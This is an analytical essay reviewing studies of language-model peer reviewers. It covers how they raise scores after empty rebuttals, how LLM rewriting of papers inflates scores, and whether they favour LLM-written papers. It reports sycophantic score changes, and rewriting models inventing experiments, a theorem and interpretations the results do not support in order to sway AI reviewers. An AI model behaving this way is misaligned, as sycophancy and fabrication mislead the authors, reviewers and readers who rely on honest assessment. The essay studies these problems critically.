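Model J raises its score by half a point after any rebuttal, so its second score doesn't reflect the quality of the rebuttal. Model K also adds half a point after an empty rebuttal, but it adds another 1.5 points when the authors are right. Its second scores could still be useful to an area chair, who could subtract the half point if every author had replied. Model L never changes its score, so its $R$ is zero, like Model J's. To distinguish these two models, a full test has to report both $R$ and the rise after an empty rebuttal.

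Wang and colleagues measured only the rise after an empty rebuttal, so Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 could resemble either J or K. Asking the models to score the paper again without any rebuttal would also be useful, because any rise would then come from being asked again. Such a rise would lower the estimate of sycophancy but leave $R$ unchanged, since it would affect both kinds of rebuttal equally.

To run the full test, researchers would need to know which criticisms are mistaken. They would also need to match the two kinds of rebuttal for length and tone, or a model that prefers longer rebuttals could appear to recognise sound ones.

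### Rebuttals that try to answer the review

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic rebuttals on a larger set of papers. It used 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025 and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play several kinds of reviewer. The "theorist" focused on formal arguments, the "empiricist" on experiments and the "pedagogical" reviewer on clarity. Each recommended accepting or rejecting the paper.

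Another agent then wrote a rebuttal to the reviews. It had to answer the most serious criticisms and cite either the reviewers' claims or published work, and it could propose changes such as extra experiments. The rebuttals therefore contained some evidence, but the agent had no new results to report. When a paper lacked an experiment, the agent could only argue or promise to add it.

After reading the rebuttals, all three reviewers agreed less with the conference's decisions. The theorist's F1 score, a measure of accuracy scaled here from 0 to 100, fell from 71.9 to 63.6. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, because the reviewers accepted many more papers that the conference had rejected.

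Their table labels two columns as false positive and false negative rates, but the numbers match the rest of the paper only if they are the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the model classified correctly. On that reading, the reviewers recommended acceptance for these shares of papers:

| Reviewer | Accepted papers, before | Accepted papers, after | Rejected papers, before | Rejected papers, after |
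|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% | 88.0% | 31.6% | 55.5% |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% | 76.3% | 11.2% | 50.2% |
| Empiricist | 45.4% | 73.5% | 12.9% | 51.5% |

Acceptance rose by 24 to 39 percentage points for rejected papers and by 12 to 28 points for accepted ones. The reviewers had already recommended many of the accepted papers, so fewer of those could gain. The larger rise for rejected papers therefore doesn't show that rebuttals helped bad papers more than good ones.

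A fairer comparison includes only papers that the reviewer first recommended rejecting. Assuming few recommendations changed from accept to reject, the theorist reversed its recommendation on about 50% of such papers when the conference had accepted them and on 35% when it had rejected them. The shares were 54% and 44% for the pedagogical reviewer, and 51% and 44% for the empiricist. All three reversed somewhat more often when the conference had accepted the paper, so the rebuttals, or a second look at the papers, did provide some information. But they also reversed more than a third of the rejections that the conference agreed with.

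These numbers may understate how well language models tell good papers from bad, because conference decisions are noisy and some of the "wrong" reversals may have been right. But Sahu and colleagues didn't sort the rebuttals by quality, and strong papers are easier to defend, so comparing accepted and rejected papers only approximates $R$.

### The same argument as a reply and side by side

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the form of a challenge matters, using questions with known answers. Kim and Khashabi drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They had eight models answer the questions and give their reasoning, then paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model, which served as the challenge. The original answer was correct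 in about half of the pairs, and the challenge was correct in the rest.

The study presented each disagreement in two ways. In the conversational version, a user challenged the model's answer in a reply. In the side-by-side version, the model saw the question and both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one. The arguments were the same in both versions, so any difference came from how they were presented. The other rows in the table show shorter replies.

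| Form of the challenge | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| Formal reply with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| "The answer should be …" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

Models accepted wrong challenges 14 points more often, and right ones 11 points more often, when the same argument came as a user's reply instead of in a side-by-side comparison. They became more agreeable in general and slightly worse at telling good challenges from bad. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 80% of the wrong challenges when they came as replies and 43% when they were shown side by side. GPT-4o-mini was the exception and accepted challenges more often in the side-by-side comparison. DeepSeek-V3 showed the usual pattern, but the difference was small and could be due to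 chance.

The last column is what Kim and Khashabi call the correction rate, which plays the same role as $R$. It was positive for every form of challenge, so even the most agreeable models were more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. A separate model graded the arguments in 319 of the disagreements. Successful challenges had better reasoning, relative to the original answer, than failed ones.

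A rebuttal without evidence most resembles the two short replies. Models accepted a wrong answer 16% of the time when a formal message contained only that answer, and 76% of the time when the user casually asserted it. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive language. However, in their examples, only the formal message included an instruction for the model to take its own earlier analysis into account, and that could explain much of the gap.

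The experiment supports the view that LLM reviewers yield to a rebuttal partly because it is presented as a reply to their own review, but it doesn't show how much a review score would change. A model answering a multiple-choice question can only keep or abandon its answer, while a reviewer can raise a score by half a point. Reviews also contain many criticisms, some right and some wrong, and few can be checked against a known answer.

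Measurement errors can also make models look more sycophantic than they are. As background, Wang and colleagues cite SycEval, a 2025 test in which models gave way to a user's challenge in 58% of cases and abandoned a correct answer in about 15%. *FIGS* (2026) repeated the SycEval procedure on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. At the rebuttal level it examined in detail, most of the answers flagged as sycophantic had not changed, and the grading model had marked the same answer differently the second time.

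That error can't occur in the rebuttal experiment, because the result is the reviewer's own score and no separate model grades it. But in both cases, repeating the measurement without a rebuttal would show how much of the apparent effect has another cause.

### How human reviewers respond

Human reviewers also raise scores after rebuttals and rarely lower them. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used original scores from 2024 and 2025 that they had saved before the reviewers changed them. In 2024, 17% of scores rose, as did 23% in 2025, and 1% fell in each year. Rarely lowering scores is therefore not in itself a sign that a language model is sycophantic.

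Authors did not reply to every review, so these figures understate the response to an actual rebuttal. At ICLR 2025, authors replied to 73% of reviews. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that about 30% of the scores in those reviews rose, and that the average change was about half a point.

That average is similar to the models' rises of 0.42 and 0.65 points, but most human reviewers left their scores unchanged, and those who raised them did so by an average of 1.7 points. The models raised nearly every score slightly. The human reviewers were also reading real rebuttals, many with new results, while the models were given rebuttals with nothing in them.

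The scales explain some of this contrast. An ICLR reviewer had to raise a score by at least one point, and often by two, so a slight change of opinion did not show in the score. The models must have used smaller steps, because their typical rise was about 0.6 points. On a coarser scale, fewer of their scores would have changed.

Two other conferences provide further human baselines. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. After the rebuttal, 29.7% of the overall scores had changed, most of them by half a point, the smallest step on that scale. At ACL 2018, another language-processing conference, 13% of scores changed, according to figures in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). Those changes probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers.

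Much of the change in human reviewers' scores has little to do with what the authors wrote in their rebuttals. Kargaran and colleagues found that the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores. Low scores tended to rise when the other reviewers had been more positive. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) had found the same at ACL 2018, where the authors' response had only a marginal, though statistically significant, influence. The human response to the rebuttal itself is therefore probably smaller than half a point, whereas the models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues responded to a rebuttal alone.

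*Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of the rebuttal from the reviewer's starting position, using about 73,000 reviews from the same two years of ICLR. A language model read each original review without its score and estimated the score the text implied. The actual score later rose in 31.9% of cases where the text sounded more positive than the score, and in 8.3% of cases where it sounded more negative. Some reviewers apparently had a higher score in mind from the start and needed little persuading.

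They then tested how well they could predict score increases in 6,705 reviews that led to a real exchange with the authors. Given one review whose score rose and one whose score didn't, they could identify the first 74.7% of the time using only information from the original reviews, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding the content of the exchange raised this to 80.4%. What the authors wrote helped predict the outcome, but most of the reliable signals were signs that the rebuttal had failed.

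Human reviewers seem to respond better to evidence than to vague assurances. Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to classify authors' replies and found that clarifications backed by evidence were associated with increased scores, and vague or generic defences with unchanged ones. These associations were much weaker than the influence of the first score. They also don't show that evidence caused the increases, because better papers may have more evidence behind them. To measure $R$ for human reviewers, researchers would have to randomly assign them sound or empty rebuttals.

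Human behaviour isn't an ideal standard either. A reviewer whose first score strongly determines the second may be ignoring good answers. If human reviewers resemble Model L more than they should, some of the difference between them and the models comes from human stubbornness.

### Differences between models and products

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 now have successors, and reviewing behaviour can change sharply between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus on 183 submissions, and of Gemini on 60. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini, and neither later version accepted a paper that its predecessor had rejected. A later model may give much lower first scores, but that doesn't show whether it will keep them when authors object.

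Wang and colleagues also found that a prestigious institution raised scores and an obscure one lowered them, but this result has already failed to carry over to other models. Lu removed the real authors' names and affiliations from EMNLP papers and had four open-weight models score both versions. For three of the four, scores rose slightly without them. The two findings don't directly contradict each other because the manipulations differed, but they are a reason to repeat the rebuttal experiment on more models before treating half a point as typical.

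The strongest evidence against a general tendency to please comes from medical research. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) wrote ten short descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and ten matching versions without the flaw. They had OpenAI and Anthropic models review all 20 descriptions under seven framings, some of which expressed confidence in the methods or appealed to authority. They also varied the user's claimed expertise.

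The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses. They more often found fault with sound excerpts. Anthropic's models recommended major revision in 14.5% of their responses to sound excerpts, and OpenAI's in 48.8%. Both vendors' models did this much more often in the consumer chat products than through the developer API.

When users claimed confidence or authority, the models were, if anything, more likely to criticise sound excerpts, although the framings as a whole had no statistically significant effect. If models simply agreed with whoever sounded sure, one would expect more lenient reviews.

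The medical experiment may conflict with the rebuttal results because the order of events differed. In the medical experiment, the user expressed confidence before the model gave an opinion. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and Kim and Khashabi, the model gave its opinion first and then received an objection. The medical excerpts were also short, with a single flaw that was easier to recognise than most weaknesses in a full paper.

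These excerpts could provide the comparison missing from the rebuttal experiment. An author who objects is right if the model has recommended major revision of a sound excerpt, but wrong if it has criticised the flawed version. Researchers could send the same confident rebuttal in both cases and count how often the model gives way, then add the relevant evidence where the author is right. The OpenAI models alone mistakenly recommended revision 509 times, but for only ten excerpts, so a convincing test would need more excerpts.

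## Score gains from rewriting alone

An author can have a language model rewrite an entire paper, which changes its vocabulary, emphasis and structure all at once. If the experiments and results stay the same, any rise in the review score comes from the presentation.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether rewriting alone raises scores, using 60 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the papers under four sets of instructions, one of which also asked for wording that would sway an AI reviewer. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the rewritten papers, giving 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's with all three reviewers. Rewriting one paper cost about 25 cents.

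Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the rewrites as cosmetic, but the rewriting model had more freedom than "cosmetic" suggests. It read the first AI review of the paper and had instructions to address every weakness the review listed, including missing comparisons and thin analysis. It couldn't run new experiments, so it could only rephrase and reorganise the existing material, draw on the appendix, or make something up.

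### Scoring the same paper twice

Baumann and colleagues do not report rescoring the unedited papers as a control, so some of the gains could come from variation between runs.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain their average, though. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. Repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With noise of 0.5 points, a single paper could easily gain half a point by luck, but the average change over 60 papers would typically be off by only about 0.1. Even at Gemini's noise level, it would typically be off by little more than 0.2.

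A control would still have been useful because it could have revealed a systematic cause unrelated to the writing, such as some other difference between the two PDFs. The 24 combinations can't rule out such a cause. They all used the same 60 papers, so they are not independent confirmations.

Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B review and edit 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review over ten rounds, and compared the first score with the last. As a control, the same model repeatedly scored the unedited papers. One set of editing instructions allowed only superficial changes. Another followed those of Baumann and colleagues but left out the parts that could lead to substantive changes.

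| Editing | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Modelled on Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Superficial changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial editing, but also for 27% of papers with no editing. The share of papers whose scores rose minus the share whose scores fell is more informative. It was −1 percentage point in the unedited control and +14 with superficial editing, a real but small effect. The result for the instructions modelled on Baumann and colleagues was weaker still, and missed Hatzel and colleagues' strict significance threshold (p = 0.012, against 0.001).

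Rejected papers gained more from superficial editing than accepted ones. Scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. When unedited rejected papers were scored again, their scores fell slightly more often than they rose, so luck in the first score doesn't explain the larger gain.

### Why the gains differ in size

Hatzel and colleagues count the papers whose scores changed, while Baumann and colleagues report the average change in points. The published shares and effect sizes are consistent with nearly every change being half a point, the smallest step on the ACL scale. If so, superficial editing raised the average score by about 0.07 points on that scale, which spans four points. This is equivalent to about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or a third of the gain that Baumann and colleagues found. Both experiments found a rise,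 and this crude conversion suggests that they differ on its size.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the rest. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite the whole paper, whereas Hatzel and colleagues had it propose specific types of edits and discarded any that failed a check. The two studies also used different models, and Hatzel and colleagues used only one, for both editing and reviewing. Hatzel and colleagues also argue that the original instructions encouraged changes that went well beyond cosmetic ones. If so, part of the 0.45 comes from new content.

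A third experiment helps test that explanation. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers in full. They told the models to improve the presentation but preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Five models reviewed the rewritten papers under a standard and a strict prompt.

| Rewriting model | Gain, standard prompt | Gain, strict prompt |
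|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Rewrites by older GPT models, which were allowed to add material, raised scores by 0.45 points, while rewrites by the newer GPT-5.5, which was not, raised them by almost nothing. This suggests that new content mattered. But Opus 4.8 worked under the same restrictions as GPT-5.5 and its rewrites raised scores by 0.38 on average, so a similar gain is possible without permission to add material. Opus 4.8 may have gone beyond its instructions, since the automatic checks protected citations, equations and figures but could not detect changes in meaning.

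Access to the first review probably mattered less. Li, Wang and colleagues ran a two-step rewrite on every paper twice, once with an AI review guiding the second step and once without a review. The guided versions scored slightly lower on average, by 0.04 points. Extra rounds didn't help much either. With Opus 4.8, most of the additional gain came in the second round, and the third added little.

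The same researchers also made rewrites that each changed one feature of the prose in one of two opposite directions, such as making claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Averaged over all of these rewrites, scores under the standard prompt hardly changed (+0.003 points). So a paper doesn't gain simply because a model has rewritten it, and the direction of the changes matters. The average change also differed between reviewers, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring papers about 0.2 points lower after rewriting and Qwen 3.5 Flash scoring them 0.1 points higher.

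If a model's score for a paper rises from 3 to 4 after a rewrite, that is only weak evidence that the rewrite helped. When the researchers grouped papers by the AI reviewer's first score, whole-paper rewriting raised the lowest group by 1.42 points and lowered the highest by 0.88. Much of this is probably regression to the mean, because scores that are low or high by chance tend to move back toward the average anyway. Grouping papers by human ratings avoids most of this problem, and the gains then ranged only from 0.10 to 0.28.

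### What the rewriting changed

To find out whether their gains came from style, Baumann and colleagues counted the words that rewriting added and removed in each paper.

| Type of word | Added per paper | Removed per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging ("may", "suggests") | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Emphasis ("strong", "robust") | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| Transitions ("however", "therefore") | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| Stock academic words ("novel", "framework") | 218.9 | 223.7 |

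The reported increases of 78% for hedging words and 45% for emphasis words compare additions with removals, so they don't mean that a rewritten paper contained 78% more hedges. The net change was 23 more hedging words and about 10 more emphasis words per paper.

The rewritten papers had more hedges and still scored higher, which suggests that LLM reviewers do not simply penalise caution. In a separate test, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that adding hedges to papers lowered their scores, and the number of hedges added may partly explain the difference. The hedged versions in that test had about 12 more hedges per 1,000 words than the originals. If the main text of an ICLR paper runs to about 6,000 words, the 23 extra hedges here come to roughly 4 per 1,000, although the two research groups used different word lists.

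The review prompt may matter too. Baumann and colleagues told their reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, and passages on limitations often use words like "may". A hedge there could help a paper even if the same hedge in the abstract would hurt it. Alternatively, the hedges may have lowered scores while other changes raised them by more. Counting the hedging words in each section and comparing the counts with the change in score could help to separate these possibilities.

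The counts are weak evidence that the edits were merely stylistic, because new analysis would also contain hedges and emphasis. Baumann and colleagues did a more informative check by reading both versions of five papers, chosen at random from those that had gained at least a point. Most changes were stylistic: abstracts became more confident, introductions listed more contributions, and conclusions made the results sound more relevant.

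Some rewrites added new content. Besides the invented experiment mentioned earlier, one paper gained a theorem that the original had not proved, and another gained a section answering questions from imaginary reviewers. Other additions were interpretations of the results that the experiments did not support. A paper on a method for making undetectable deepfakes gained a section on societal impact, which Baumann and colleagues concede was a reasonable addition.

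In these papers, the rewriting changed the claims as well as the prose. A reviewer that raises its score for an invented experiment has failed to detect a fabrication, which is a different fault from favoring confident prose. The five papers were picked for their large gains, so they can't show how common such additions were or how much of the 0.45-point gain came from them. When Hatzel and colleagues allowed their editing model to fabricate evidence, scores improved less than with superficial edits, so invented material doesn't always produce larger gains. Rescoring only the rewrites that contained no new claims would give a better estimate of the effect of presentation alone.

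### Whether clearer papers deserve higher scores

The higher scores may be deserved, because rewriting can make a paper better. Reviewers are supposed to consider clarity, and a paper is more useful to readers when it explains its method well. The reviewers in the experiment were also told to judge whether a paper gave enough detail to reproduce the work and explained how it related to earlier research. A rewrite can improve a paper on both counts without any new result, for instance by moving a detail from the appendix into the main text.

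Baumann and colleagues accept that a language model can make a manuscript more readable, but point out that their rewrites had no human oversight, added no experiments, and targeted the AI reviewer's preferences rather than substance. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, so an unchecked rewrite exposes them to charges of plagiarism or misconduct. Even if rewriting made each paper clearer, it would also make papers more alike.

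This reply is mostly about whether authors should rewrite papers this way. It is a good argument against submitting a paper with an invented theorem, but it doesn't show that a clearer paper should get the same score as before. The purpose of an edit doesn't show this either, because a sentence rewritten to please a reviewer may also be easier to understand.

The separate scores that reviewers give for presentation, soundness and contribution are better evidence against the objection. If a rewritten paper scored higher because it was clearer, its presentation score should have risen along with its overall score. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the two were only weakly correlated (−0.06 to 0.30). For most reviewers, changes in the overall score correlated more strongly with the scores for soundness and contribution (up to 0.80 for contribution). Those two scores are meant to reflect the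 science, which the rewriting was supposed to leave unchanged.

The strict prompt included an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the reviewer's scientific assessment, but Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores more under that prompt than under the standard one.

Neither finding is decisive. Presentation scores run from 1 to 4 and hardly moved for some reviewers, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Clarity can also legitimately affect a soundness score, since a reviewer who misreads an unclear description may see a flaw that isn't there and withdraw the criticism when the description improves. Still, if clarity were the main cause, one would expect at least some reviewers to show a strong correlation with presentation scores, and none did.

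None of these experiments had human reviewers score both the original and the rewritten papers. Hatzel and colleagues call such a comparison the best test of whether edits are real improvements. In a review that Baumann and colleagues printed in their appendix, GPT-5.1 gave a draft of their paper an 8 and also listed the lack of a blinded human evaluation among its weaknesses.

Such a study would randomly assign each reviewer the original or the rewritten version of a paper without saying which it was. If people also scored the rewritten papers about half a point higher, the models' response would look like ordinary reviewing, but if people scored them no higher than the originals, it would look like bias. Human scores are so noisy that the study would probably need several hundred reviews to detect a half-point difference.

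The reply's last claim, that papers would become more alike, doesn't depend on the answer. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were between papers. Average similarity rose 6.5% after rewriting, from 0.497 to 0.529. They report 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, so the comparison probably included several versions of the same papers. Each paper also appears in many pairs, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

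Papers rewritten by the same two models should converge somewhat, since each model has its own typical phrasing. Papers would probably converge less if authors used a wider range of models or kept only the edits they liked.

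## Preference for papers written by language models

If rewriting by a language model can raise a paper's score, a paper that a model wrote from the start might score even higher. *LLM-REVal* found such an advantage for wholly generated papers. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of one among LLM-assisted papers at real conferences.

### Self-preference and preference for LLM text

Two biases could give papers written by language models an advantage. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from others. Preference for LLM text is a tendency to rate text from any language model above equally good human text. A conference could limit self-preference by reviewing with a model that few authors use, but this wouldn't help if that model also favors text from other language models.

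Here are invented scores from two models, V and W, for equally good papers by three authors:

| Author of the paper | Score from V | Score from W |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| V | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| W | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Each of the two models scores the other's papers 0.4 points higher than human papers, which is a preference for LLM text. Each scores its own papers 0.8 points higher than human papers, and the extra 0.4 is self-preference. W also scores human papers one point higher than the other model does, but that difference in leniency is neither of these biases.

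An experimenter who had V review only its own papers and human ones would measure the 0.8 bonus but couldn't tell how much of it came from self-preference and how much from a general preference for LLM text. Adding W as a second reviewer helps, but W might give V's papers a smaller bonus only because its general preference for LLM text is weaker. To separate the two biases, several models have to review one another's papers.

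Such a grid also largely controls for differences in paper quality. If V's papers are better than the human ones, both reviewers should score them higher, so any extra increase from V still indicates self-preference. A general preference for LLM text is harder to establish, because generated papers would also score higher if they were better.

### Generated papers on matched topics

*LLM-REVal* compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten machine learning topics, with 100 generated papers on the same subjects. To generate each paper, a program took keywords from the human papers, searched the literature, had DeepSeek-R1 propose ideas, and designed experiments for the best one. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR template, and the program removed any references it couldn't verify.

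DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all 200 papers in a simulated conference. It played three reviewers, who each gave a score before and after a rebuttal, and an area chair, who gave one score. A paper's final score was the average of these seven scores, and the simulation accepted every paper with a final score of at least 6.

| Papers | Average score | Pairings won | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
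| Generated | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

The pairings matched papers with the same keywords, and the remaining 8% were ties.

The simulated reviewers had some ability to judge papers. In a separate test on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.50. But that test left out borderline papers, which makes the agreement higher than it would be on ordinary submissions.

### How 0.28 points becomes 29 percentage points

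The generated papers scored only 0.28 points higher on a ten-point scale, but their acceptance rate was 29 percentage points higher. The scores were clustered around the acceptance threshold, so a small difference in score changed many decisions.

An average of seven whole-number scores changes in steps of one seventh, or 0.14 points, so the gap is about two steps. A paper with five 6s and two 5s averages 5.71, and the simulation rejects it. If both 5s become 6s, the average rises to 6 and the simulation accepts it.

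The number of papers affected depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose that both groups of scores follow a bell curve with the published averages and the same standard deviation. The acceptance rates would then be as follows, with the cut-off half a step below 6 because an average of exactly 6 passes:

| Standard deviation | Human papers accepted | Generated papers accepted | Difference |
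|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 51% | 78% | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 51% | 72% | 21 points |
| 1.0 | 50% | 61% | 11 points |

The first row is close to the published rates of 49% and 78%. Human scores vary much more. The average of four human reviews of an ICLR paper has a standard deviation of roughly 1.1, and with that spread a lead of 0.28 points would raise the acceptance rate by about 10 percentage points. The threshold also matters. With the narrow spread and a threshold of 7, the simulation would have rejected nearly every paper of either kind.

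The pairings add little independent evidence. If one draws a human-written paper and a generated paper at random from the two narrow score distributions, the generated paper wins about 65% of the time and the human paper 25%, almost exactly as published. The average gap, the win rate and the acceptance rate therefore all reflect the same finding. That finding is unlikely to be chance, because with 100 papers in each group and this spread of scores, the gap is about five times its standard error.

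### Other models as reviewers

Because DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, the main result could reflect either bias. The researchers repeated the reviews on three of the ten topics with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3. They published these average scores, which do not include Qwen3's:

| Reviewer | Human papers | Generated papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
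| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

All three reviewers scored the generated papers higher, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1's gap is about the average of the other two, so there is no sign that it favoured its own family. But three topics provide only about 30 papers of each kind, too few to rule out a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points between reviewers. The authoring models also all came from one family, so the test can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would have favoured papers by GPT or Gemini less.

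### Invented results and a small human check

Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the program had the model predict the results. This gave the generated papers an advantage unrelated to their prose, because real experiments often give mixed results, while predicted results can fit a paper's argument perfectly. DeepSeek-R1 had no way to check the results and may have rewarded convincing invented ones. That would be a serious failure, but a different one from favouring LLM text.

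Thirteen people with at least graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, compared 15 pairs of papers without knowing which were generated. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the generated one in 33.3%, so their judgements do not suggest that the generated papers were better.

Two people judged each pair, so these percentages represent 17 and 10 of the 30 judgements; the other three were ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

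The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. The researchers used the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, in which the generated papers led by about 0.8 points on average. Any noisy reviewer scores some papers too high and others too low, so the pairs where generated papers lead by the most will include many errors in their favour. Human judges would then disagree with the reviewer on these pairs even if it had no bias. The check shows that DeepSeek-R1's most lopsided verdicts were unreliable, but not which kind of paper people would prefer across all 100 pairs.

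The researchers also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide who had written them. This probably made those papers less convincing, so people might have preferred them more strongly if they had been complete.

### Style, subject and declared authorship

A polishing test came closer to isolating the effect of the prose. The researchers had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. At a polishing level of 40%, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain, made without inventing any results, is nearly as large as the score gap between human and generated papers.

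Some of the gain may be regression to the mean, because the papers started well below the 5.94 average of all the human-written papers, but that would not explain why scores rose further as the share of polished text increased. The researchers don't report a control in which DeepSeek-R1 rescored the unpolished papers.

They also looked for stylistic features that might explain the preference. Papers with more varied vocabulary scored higher (a correlation of 0.28), while papers with more subordinate clauses scored lower (−0.27). These correlations pool human and generated papers, which is a problem because the generated papers had more varied vocabulary, fewer subordinate clauses and higher scores. Given the spread estimated above, any feature that perfectly identified the generated papers would correlate with the score at about 0.35, even if it had no effect on the reviewer. Calculating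 the correlations separately for human and generated papers would remove this problem.

Subject matter may also contribute to this preference. The researchers counted words such as "bias", "risk", "attack" and "limitation" in the abstracts. More of these words went with lower scores for human papers but higher scores for generated ones. The researchers conclude that LLM reviewers undervalue critical research unless it is framed positively. But the word list is crude, because it also includes "gap", "drop" and "challenging", which appear in abstracts on any subject.

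Their other evidence for this conclusion is the 5% of human papers that the simulation still rejected after five rounds of revision. Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have given the originals about 5.5, so it didn't score them lower than people had. At most, it undervalued them relative to other papers, whose scores it raised more.

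An LLM reviewer could also favour generated papers because it recognises AI authorship and approves of it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewers react to declared authorship in a preliminary study of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The study changed only the section in which authors must state how they used AI, and six AI reviewers, five of them language models, rated the versions.

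All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said that the authors had used no AI. Statements that disclosed AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Since the reviewers didn't favour declared AI authorship, the advantage in *LLM-REVal*, if it is real, probably comes from the papers' text or content, and disclosing AI authorship might cancel part of it.

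### LLM-assisted papers in real reviews

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used a word-frequency detector to classify each text as LLM-assisted or human. They didn't know which model had helped with which text, so their data can reveal a preference for LLM text but can't distinguish it from a model's preference for its own text.

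Their main analysis covers ICLR 2024 and 2025, where the average scores were:

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. The difference of 0.38 points looks like favouritism.

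A regression expresses the same comparison and can also adjust for research area:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_i + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 P_i T_{ij} + A_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the score that review $j$ gives paper $i$. $P_i$ is 1 for an LLM-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, $T_{ij}$ does the same for the review, $A_i$ adjusts for the research area, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Without the adjustment, the coefficients come straight from the table:

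- $\beta_0 = 5.12$, the average for a human review of a human-written paper
- $\beta_1 = 4.15 - 5.12 = -0.97$, the difference for LLM-assisted papers under human review
- $\beta_2 = 5.37 - 5.12 = 0.25$, the effect of an assisted review on human-written papers
- $\beta_3 = (4.78 - 4.15) - (5.37 - 5.12) = 0.38$, the extra effect on LLM-assisted papers

The last coefficient is the interaction term. Adjusting for research area leaves it at 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53.

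### Paper quality as a confounder

The interaction can be positive even if no reviewer cares who wrote a paper. Suppose that assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of human-written papers are weak, assisted reviews raise scores by an average of 0.4 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.2 points for human-written ones. The interaction is the difference, 0.2 points, even though the reviewers treated equally good papers the same.

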